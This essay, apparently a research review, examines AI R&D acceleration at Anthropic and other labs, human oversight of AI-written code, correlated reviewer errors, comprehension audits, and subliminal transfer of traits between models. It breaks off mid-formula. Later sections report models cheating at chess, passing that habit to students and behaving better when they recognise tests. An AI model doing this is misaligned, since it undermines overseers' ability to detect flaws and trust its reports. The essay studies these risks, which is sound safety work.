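None of these figures measures acceleration. The most thorough attempt to measure it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

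METR had unusual access. Its list of what it saw, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes data on pre-training and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR still saw less than an employee might, because it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or the unreleased models.

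METR based its public estimate on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind combines many benchmarks into one scale by fitting a curve such as

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A statistical program estimates all these numbers together. Two models that never took the same test can then share a scale, as long as other models link the tests. Anthropic's version includes many private benchmarks, so its numbers aren't comparable with the ones Epoch AI publishes.

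Acceleration is the index's rate of increase after October 2025 divided by its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the index had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year in the later one, the acceleration would be 1.9. METR estimates that Anthropic's acceleration was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which means that the company made roughly two years of its earlier progress in one.

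Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the gap between this and the Anthropic-only estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, which would make the old slope too shallow and the ratio too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

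Including the latest unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This makes it less convincing that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and then continued at the old rate, which, as Mowshowitz points out, one can still argue from the public models alone. The result also surprised informed people such as Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

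METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors played a part when progress first picked up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. A company could be improving twice as fast at those tasks but hardly any faster at messier work.

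Readers can't check the most important part of the case. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and list what it had to leave out. But the missing parts include the grounds for the 80 per cent and the analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to weigh it.

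The assessment is still much better evidence than a staff poll, because people outside the company chose what to analyse and looked at models the public had not seen. On the public evidence alone, "faster than before" is well supported and "twice as fast" is a reasonable central guess, while the 80 per cent figure is an expert opinion.

### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In spring 2026, people usually estimated how much AI was speeding up overall AI progress from how much it sped up individual work. *My picture of the present in AI*, for example, starts from engineers working 1.6 times as fast and concludes that overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

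Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, works backwards, asking how much AI must have sped up the researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress.

Cotra first separates better methods from bigger training runs. Suppose better methods normally supply a share $s$ of progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To multiply the overall pace by $a$, the pace of better methods has to rise by a factor of

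$$m=1+\frac{a-1}{s}$$

$m$ is 2.5 for a doubling if methods account for two-thirds of progress, and 3 if they account for half. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's contribution to it are uncertain.

To convert from methods to labour, Cotra uses the same kind of labour-and-compute formula as Greenblatt, but gives the two inputs equal exponents of one half. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by a factor of $m^2$, which is 4 to 9.

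Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up two years' worth of discoveries in one year, while its human workforce grows by only one year's worth of hiring. AI has to make up the difference, which grows for as long as the faster pace lasts. Cotra guesses that after several months at this pace, the uplift must be around 10.

The logic is sound, but squaring a number magnifies any error in it. The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates. It assumes that methods normally supply two-thirds of progress and that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration, and it omits the allowance for harder ideas.

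| METR's estimate of acceleration | Speed-up in methods due to AI | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest) | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 2.9 (highest) | 3.3 | 10.8 |

The allowance for harder ideas would have to more than double the main estimate of uplift to bring it to 10. Cotra says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower, and finds support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who now put their uplift at about 12. Those reports are also self-estimates, which METR's trial showed can be very unreliable.

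METR's pilot suggests a lower figure. If Greenblatt's 1.6 was right for the models of early 2026, and Fable 5 adds a factor of 1.8, the uplift over no AI would be about 2.9. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a guess by a result from a single task. It may also be too low for Anthropic's researchers, who have stronger internal models than Fable 5 and can run many more of them at once, but 2.9 is still far below 10.

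### Who gets credit for the chips

Tadepalli thinks METR gave AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that a company has a strong incentive to give its researchers more chips for experiments when they become more productive.

Suppose AI help doubles research labour and the company doubles experiment compute to match. In Greenblatt's formula, the extra labour alone multiplies the pace of software progress by $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46, and the extra compute alone by $2^{0.45}$, or 1.37. Together they double it, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If METR attributed this combined effect to AI, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half, to 55 per cent of 80 per cent, or 44 per cent.

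The argument also weakens the case for Cotra's tenfold figure. When labour and experiment compute rise together, speeding up methods by a given factor requires uplift of only that factor, instead of its square. The uplift needed for METR's main estimate then drops from 4.3 to 2.1, close to what the pilot suggests.

Tadepalli's argument is weakest on the extra compute, which he infers from what a sensible company would do. Anthropic could certainly afford it, since Todd puts its revenue growth at about tenfold a year. But more chips for experiments may mean fewer for customers or for the next training run, and the cost of diverting them rises with each batch. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI would deserve 80 per cent of the credit after all only if the cost of an additional chip rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling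 of experiment compute. In the formula, a company facing such costs would add only about 23 per cent more compute when its labour doubled.

The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic might not have wanted the extra experiments without AI help. In that sense AI may have caused the whole gain by making the chips useful, though the same help would have achieved less without them. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers this a charitable reading of METR's 80 per cent. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what happens if the supply of chips stops growing. Anthropic could largely settle the matter by publishing how much its experiment compute grew.

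### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more compute and to investment in its organisation.

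AI nevertheless wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. So a company can have AI write most of its code without making measurably faster progress, which is a good reason to treat Anthropic's 80 per cent figure with caution.

The two companies may simply differ. *My picture of the present in AI* described Google DeepMind's models in the spring as substantially worse than the best at coding and at acting as agents, and guessed that they sped up its staff much less. That assessment predates Gemini 4. The companies also use different indexes, and no outside group has analyzed both the same way.

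Six weeks later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The interview, published on 29 November, is reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps to build its successors, a much looser use of the term than AI building them without human work. The gains may have come after the period the October report covered, but a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a company's own index, and the index had shown no acceleration.

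In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced two goals, first an automated research intern and then a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company said in September 2026 that it had built the intern. But OpenAI decides for itself what counts as an intern, and an intern could be very useful without speeding up overall progress much. The hundredfold increase in the share of OpenAI's research compute that runs its coding models is a firmer measure, but only of how heavily the company uses AI. Heavy use is compatible with either Anthropic's result or Google DeepMind's.

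## Whether people can still check the work

AI companies publish figures on how much of their research AI systems do, but none on how well their staff understand the results, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its R&D work in August 2026, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised it, redirected it and approved the result. A person can do this without understanding what Claude built.

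### How much oversight the work needs and gets

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by finding errors in AI-written code. It distinguishes how much oversight the work needs (demand), how much people could give (capacity) and how much they do give (achieved oversight). The oversight gap is demand minus achieved oversight, so a company with excellent reviewers can still have a gap if it skips reviews because it thinks they take too long.

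| Quantity | Proposed ways to track it |
|---|---|
| Demand | Misbehaviour in tests; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research; AI involvement in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI systems may do without approval; whether people working with AI outperform AI alone |
| Capacity | Share of staged sabotage that the company's checks catch; staff reports on how much AI helps them with oversight; number and seniority of researchers |
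| Achieved oversight | Hours that researchers spend on checking; oversight of AI's part in high-stakes decisions; share of AI-written work that turns out faulty, broken down by how closely people reviewed it; number of researchers |

The share of faulty work comes closest to measuring the gap. But a company can count only the faults that somebody finds, so its record would appear to improve if it stopped looking. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with easier measures, such as time tracking and permission lists, and want governments to arrange confidential reporting of some sensitive measures.

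Automation could narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it, though they may spend that time on new research instead. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them around the clock, which few employees would accept. AI systems may also come to make fewer mistakes than people. Reading the reasoning that models write out has also helped reviewers, but AISI reported in December 2026 that this is becoming less reliable.

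### More code than people can read

The simplest reason to expect a wider gap is that there will be more code to read. Suppose a company's engineers read all of its new code, and then output rises eightfold, as it did at Anthropic, while better tools let them read twice as fast. In the same time, they can now read only a quarter of the code. To read all of it, an engineer who spent one day a week on reviews would need four. Some of the increase is only wordier code, but someone still has to read it.

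Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. A company can relieve it by producing less code or reviewing less of it, and some researchers are reading less. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI's Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

They also looked for the effect in more than 2,000 open-source AI projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183 per cent. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But comments per thousand lines fell to 46 per cent of their 2024 level for these changes, and to 36 per cent for changes with signs of AI use. Reviewers therefore seem to be writing about as many comments as in 2024, or slightly more, on nearly three times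 as much code.

Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code has improved, or that AI reviewers now make the routine remarks. The drop in reviewing is clearer among 42 accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, mostly with automated tools. People reviewed about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by 2026, or about 40 per cent in a fixed set of active projects. These figures don't show what happens inside AI companies, but they are consistent with what employees there describe.

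Faster progress also leaves less time for each check. If a company progresses twice as fast, a capability gain that used to take a year takes six months, and testers have half as long to study it before the next one. If the company keeps its old release schedule, each new model improves more on the last one, and a wrong decision to train or release it matters more.

### Skills that fade with disuse

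Industrial engineers met a similar problem decades ago. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators who monitor automated plants and take control when something goes wrong. Operators lose skills they don't use, so someone who once ran the plant by hand is out of practice when an emergency requires more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the supervisors of the time were relying on skills they had gained from years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

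Vigilance studies also found that even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making people keep a log doesn't reliably solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring a person to approve every code change may have the same weakness, since they could approve changes without taking them in.

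A 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, gives some evidence that this applies to programmers. Developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average didn't save a significant amount of time. The participants were learning something new, so the experiment is better evidence about future engineers than about experienced ones who stop writing code. But experienced people can lose track too. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

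Attention and reaction time matter less for a researcher than for a plant operator, because the operator may have only seconds to react, while the researcher can usually stop a job and spend a week studying it. Lost knowledge matters just as much for both, because extra time is little help to someone who no longer knows how the system fits together.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She added that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient. An AI company that did this would give up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

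AI systems may also produce designs that no person would have thought of. Bainbridge called the task of monitoring a computer "impossible" when the computer is used because human judgement isn't good enough, since people then have no basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. This argument is too pessimistic for designs with a clear test, such as AlphaEvolve's chip circuits, but it is stronger for a new mixture of training data, whose effects on a model nobody can fully specify in advance. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm reviewers long before the designs exceed what experts can understand. They are probably right, because researchers have already stopped reading code they could understand.

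### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can read as fast as other AI systems write, so they could do much of the checking. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they go into the company's codebase. Anthropic analyzed past changes and found that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, before they reached users.

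Strong engineers had written and missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement. But the other two-thirds would still have got through, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of false alarms, which also take up engineers' time. The bugs had also all caused visible trouble eventually, whereas a bug that slightly distorts a training run may never cause an incident. And Claude was largely checking human work in this analysis. It now writes most of the code, and may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

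AI reviewers sometimes check things that human reviewers don't. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from journals in the Nature family. Some were impressed that AI reviewers had opened the papers' code and found problems in it, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have done so. But for one paper, the expert judging whether the AI reviewers were right used Claude Code to find out, so a judgment attributed to a person relied on AI.

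*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models can reject correct code and accept faulty code, and that their explanations may not justify the verdict. More elaborate instructions could make them criticise correct code more. *The End of Code Review* (2026) nevertheless argues that coding agents can replace human inspection if several independent agents must agree to each change. It concedes that a model may overlook the security flaws it tends to write, and recommends specialised models for security reviews.

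A formal proof is a much stronger check than another model's opinion. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Programmers usually look for crashes by fuzz testing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzz testing can't rule out a crash, whereas a proof covers every permitted input.

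Nobody has to read the proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), because a proof checker, an ordinary program, tests every step and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. Claude's mistakes can therefore get through only if the checker is faulty.

People still have to examine what Claude proved. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of one type of chip running Linux. Within those limits, the programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library could meet that standard and still display the wrong picture. Proofs like these could make much of the software around an AI model more trustworthy, but they help far less with the model itself, because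 nobody can fully specify what good behaviour would be for it.

### Reviewers who miss the same errors

Where no proof is possible, a company can stack several reviews, but the benefit depends on whether the reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. If they miss exactly the same errors, together they still miss 10 per cent, and the second review adds nothing. The general formula is

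$$P(\text{both miss})=m_1m_2+\phi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\phi$ is the correlation between the reviewers' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and, for two equally good reviewers, 1 if they coincide completely.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this correlation between nine AI models acting as judges and found an average of 0.39. At that correlation, the two reviewers in the example would both miss 4.5 per cent of errors. The second review would cut the number of missed errors by about half, rather than by the nine-tenths expected if the reviewers missed errors independently.

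With an average correlation of $\phi$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. For these nine, that comes to 2.18. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items, or 51 in total, where independence predicts fewer than one.

Models from the same family share much of their design and training, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) adds that a reviewer given only the code can only check whether it is consistent with itself. An external specification of what the code should do lets the reviewer catch code that is consistent but does the wrong thing.

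Choosing reviewers from different companies helps less when their models make the same mistakes, and they often can. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key, since two good models that both gave the right answer would then be marked wrong.

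Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated stronger models because it marked right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A builder that grades a more capable successor could underrate it for the same reason.

Even a model with a different design may not be a very independent check. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that writes no text and returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On the errors Jev was most confident about, language models gave the same verdict 96 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The developers' more expensive models repeated these errors too. On criteria with several grades, the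 models agreed with one another more than with human raters. Some of that disagreement may not be the models' fault, because the raters may have followed conventions that the instructions didn't mention.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used planted errors to avoid disputes over the right answers. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 items, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. One review by a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors, and a second raised the total to 64. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did the second review instead, the total was 85, which still left 65 errors undetected. Two reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96 if their misses had been statistically independent.

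The gain may come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. A lightweight Google model was no better than Claude as a single reviewer, which suggests that using a different model isn't enough. The experiment was also small, and a simple program matched comments to errors.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains why lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean fewer shared errors. If a company uses two reviewers that each miss 10 per cent of errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.39, both will miss 4.5 per cent of errors. If it replaces one with a weaker model that misses 40 per cent, both will miss 5.5 per cent, even if the correlation falls to 0.1.

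A strong AI reviewer from another company is worth adding, but multiplying the miss rates together will badly underestimate how many errors get through, because the reviewers tend to miss the same ones. People are useful reviewers partly because their mistakes may differ from those of AI systems, but only if they understand the work.

### Testing whether people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing this directly with a comprehension audit. Independent experts pick a piece of research, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method. The people responsible for it then have to explain it at short notice in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. They may use AI tools to find and display material but not to produce answers.

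The team needs to understand deeply the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions, and to know the findings and analysis well. No one person has to know everything, as long as someone on the team can answer for each important part. The auditors don't ask for the root causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody in the industry can reliably explain.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. After a failure, the team has to stop developing the work, and the company has to pause every release that depends on it, until the team has fixed the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases.

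Auditors would check only a sample. If a fraction $f$ of all research would fail, the chance that at least one of $n$ randomly chosen audits finds a failure is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5 per cent, it takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one badly understood component. Bodkin and colleagues would also let auditors choose work that looks risky, for example because people spent little time reviewing it.

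The proposed pilot would consist of 22 audits over three months. If 10 per cent of the research would fail an audit, this would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit respectively, not counting the work of giving auditors access. The company would not have to pause anything if an audit in the pilot found a failure.

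A binding scheme would slow work much more than those hours suggest. Besides the pauses, people who might be audited at short notice would have to understand all their work, not just the pieces auditors chose. In the example where output rises eightfold and reading speed doubles, reading everything would take four times as long as before, unless people cut that output to a quarter. The audits don't require anyone to read every line, so the slowdown should be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

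The scheme could also fail if auditors who depend on a company for money or access are reluctant to reject its work, or if competing companies weaken the standard. Teams may cram for an audit, which is why they get little notice of it. If a pilot found no problems, that could be because the staff understood their work or because the auditors asked the wrong questions, and the pilot could not show which.

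A pass would not show that the research is right, either, because errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of understanding under the proposed grading rules. A team could also explain every step of how it built a model without knowing that the model had picked up a trait that no reviewer could see in the training data.

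## What a system passes on to the one it builds

Suppose an AI system has learned to cheat on tests, and it writes training data for its successor, grades the successor's answers and edits the training code. The successor might cheat too. If the training data contains invented test results, a reviewer can find and remove those examples. But the data may show no sign of the cheating, and then people can only discover the problem by studying the successor itself.

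### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that have nothing to do with the trait. Their main experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers turn a language model into the teacher by telling it that it loves owls.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
3. Software throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
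4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. They never tell it anything about owls.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student names owls more often than the original model does. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model and several animals. Training on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favoured wolves raised the share of the student's answers mentioning wolves from 9 per cent to as much as 50 per cent.

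Filtering out mentions of wolves can't prevent this, because the lists contain only numbers. The signal seems to lie in small statistical patterns in the teacher's output. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within each answer or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. The effect also largely disappears when the teacher and student come from different original models. Cloud and colleagues could pass on a preference for owls between copies of one model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

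A fondness for owls is harmless and easy to produce with a one-line instruction. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests traits closer to the ones that worry safety researchers. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27 to 44 per cent, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 27. When the researchers allowed only certain layers of both networks to change, the student reached 60 per cent.

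The researchers also trained teachers to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on number lists from these teachers answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never on the others. In a third experiment, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game that a player can win only by tampering with it. Its students, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58 per cent of games. The original model tried to cheat in 11 per cent, and students of teachers without the cheating habit did so in at most 7 per cent.

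The chess result matters most here, since reward hacking is a flaw that real builders have. But in both the French and the chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens as well as from the numbers it wrote. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 to learn the French habit, and at the end of training it answered 8.5 per cent of the relevant prompts in French. Dubiński and colleagues present their results as proof that such transfer can happen and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training.

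### Why the starting weights matter

The same weights determine how a network continues a list of numbers and which animal it names, so training it on one task can change how it does the other. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) sets out the mathematical argument, which originated with Cloud and colleagues.

Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that turned the original model into the teacher. Let $J$ be the table of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. The student starts from the original weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by roughly $J\Delta$. One training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by

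$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether the step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^{\top}\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\;\ge\;0$$

A square can't be negative, so the first step never leads away from the teacher. It leads towards the teacher unless the change in weights has no effect on the numbers.

In a network with two weights and one output, the output might rise by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. If the teacher's weights have shifted from the student's by 0.1 and 0.3, its output is 0.5 higher. With a step size of 0.1, training the student to match that output moves its weights by 0.1 and 0.05. Both weights move in the same direction as the teacher's, although the student was trained on only one number. If the teacher's shift was a training step towards a preference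 for owls, the student's step also brings it closer to that preference.

A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the product is no longer a square. The step may move the student towards the teacher or away from it.

The argument covers only the first step of training, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) examined the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on images of digits, yet it recognised 55 per cent of them on average, compared with about 10 per cent by chance.

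On 78 per cent of the steps, the update that taught the student the extra outputs also pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers removed this small component from every step, the student learned the extra outputs just as well but recognised only 10 per cent of the digits, so the weak alignment caused the transfer. But removing the component requires knowing which trait to look for.

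*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives two further predictions for this kind of network and confirms them experimentally. The student picks up more of the trait when it matches more of the extra outputs, and when it trains on random noise rather than real images, because noise exercises more of the network.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal signals in a fairly constant direction, known as a steering vector. The shift also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns a similar shift and so acquires the preference for cats. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the students picked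 up almost none of the trait. Other models represent cats differently, so training them on the same numbers doesn't produce the same shift.

A single direction probably doesn't fully explain how a skill passes from teacher to student. On letter counting, the best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find reached 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for their best student. On words with more than ten of the letter in question, which were absent from the teacher's training, the vector got none right and the student got 11 per cent.

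### How much of this could happen in practice

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artefact of one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which developers freeze the original weights and train a small correction to add to them. They found that the effect was strongest with corrections of medium size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers did so only when the conversation began with the same standard introduction as its training examples. Without the introduction, the figure was 13 per cent. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training. But the effect doesn't always depend on a low-rank correction, because the digit network had none. Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning reliably in OpenAI's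 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so it is unclear whether that training was low-rank.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 traits and found that transfer of any one trait varied a lot, while related traits formed consistent clusters. A test for the teacher's exact flaw could therefore miss a related flaw in the student.

This route requires a shared starting point, which limits the danger between generations. A successor pre-trained from random weights does not share its builder's starting weights, so it should be largely safe. The risk is greater in post-training, where developers often make several specialist teachers and a final student from the same pre-trained model. Developers could reduce the risk by having a model from another family write or paraphrase the data, if they can accept that model's own habits.

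Grades may be a second way for a system to pass on its traits. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained student models by reinforcement learning with scores from a judge, a language model with a hidden trait. The students never saw any text from the judge, but they picked up the trait in 17 of 48 set-ups, including some in which they wrote only numbers. When the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's, the transfer stopped. A company that avoids training on its old model's text could therefore still pass on that model's traits by using it as a grader.

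People could also exploit such effects deliberately, by planting a hidden behaviour in a model whose outputs others will train on.

Testing the finished student is a better safeguard than inspecting its data, but testers have to use the right prompts. A tester who never used a female name would have found nothing wrong with the French-speaking students. Lermen (2026) adds in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that models can often tell when they are being tested and may behave better than usual. In April 2026 Anthropic examined the internal signals of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of this awareness in 29 per cent of test transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed these signals, misbehaviour increased modestly. A flaw that shows up only outside tests could pass from one generation to the next without anyone noticing.

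### Errors that add up over generations

A small risk at each step can become a large one if the process repeats often enough. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, applies this to alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. If an alignment method is 99.9 per cent accurate, Clark writes, the figure falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. The formula is

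$$P(\text{property survives }n\text{ generations})=0.999^{\,n}$$

The arithmetic is right, and the formula fits if "99.9 per cent accurate" means that each successor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the property completely. But the phrase could also mean that the method makes every successor slightly worse, or that it works on 99.9 per cent of prompts, and the formula doesn't describe either of those cases.

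The time each generation takes also matters. If a company builds a new generation every two months, 50 generations take more than eight years and 500 take 83. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold, completed 80 rounds in two weeks. At that pace, 500 would take about three months. The calculation is therefore more worrying for fast automated loops than for whole new models.

Clark's calculation also assumes that the risk is the same in every generation and that losses are independent. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the method is perfect and a 10 per cent chance that it fails in 1 per cent of generations. The average risk is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance of surviving 500 generations is 90 per cent instead of 61 per cent. But the risk may grow as the systems become more capable. If it starts at 1 in 1,000 and rises by 1 per cent with each generation, the chance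 of surviving 200 generations is 53 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a constant risk. Clark recognises this danger and asks for a theoretical reason to expect that a method will keep working on smarter systems.

The most important assumption is that nobody ever repairs a loss. Let $e$ be the chance that a generation loses the property and $c$ the chance that people restore it in the next generation if it is missing. The chance $x_n$ that generation $n$ has the property then follows

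$$x_{n+1}=(1-e)\,x_n+c\,(1-x_n)$$

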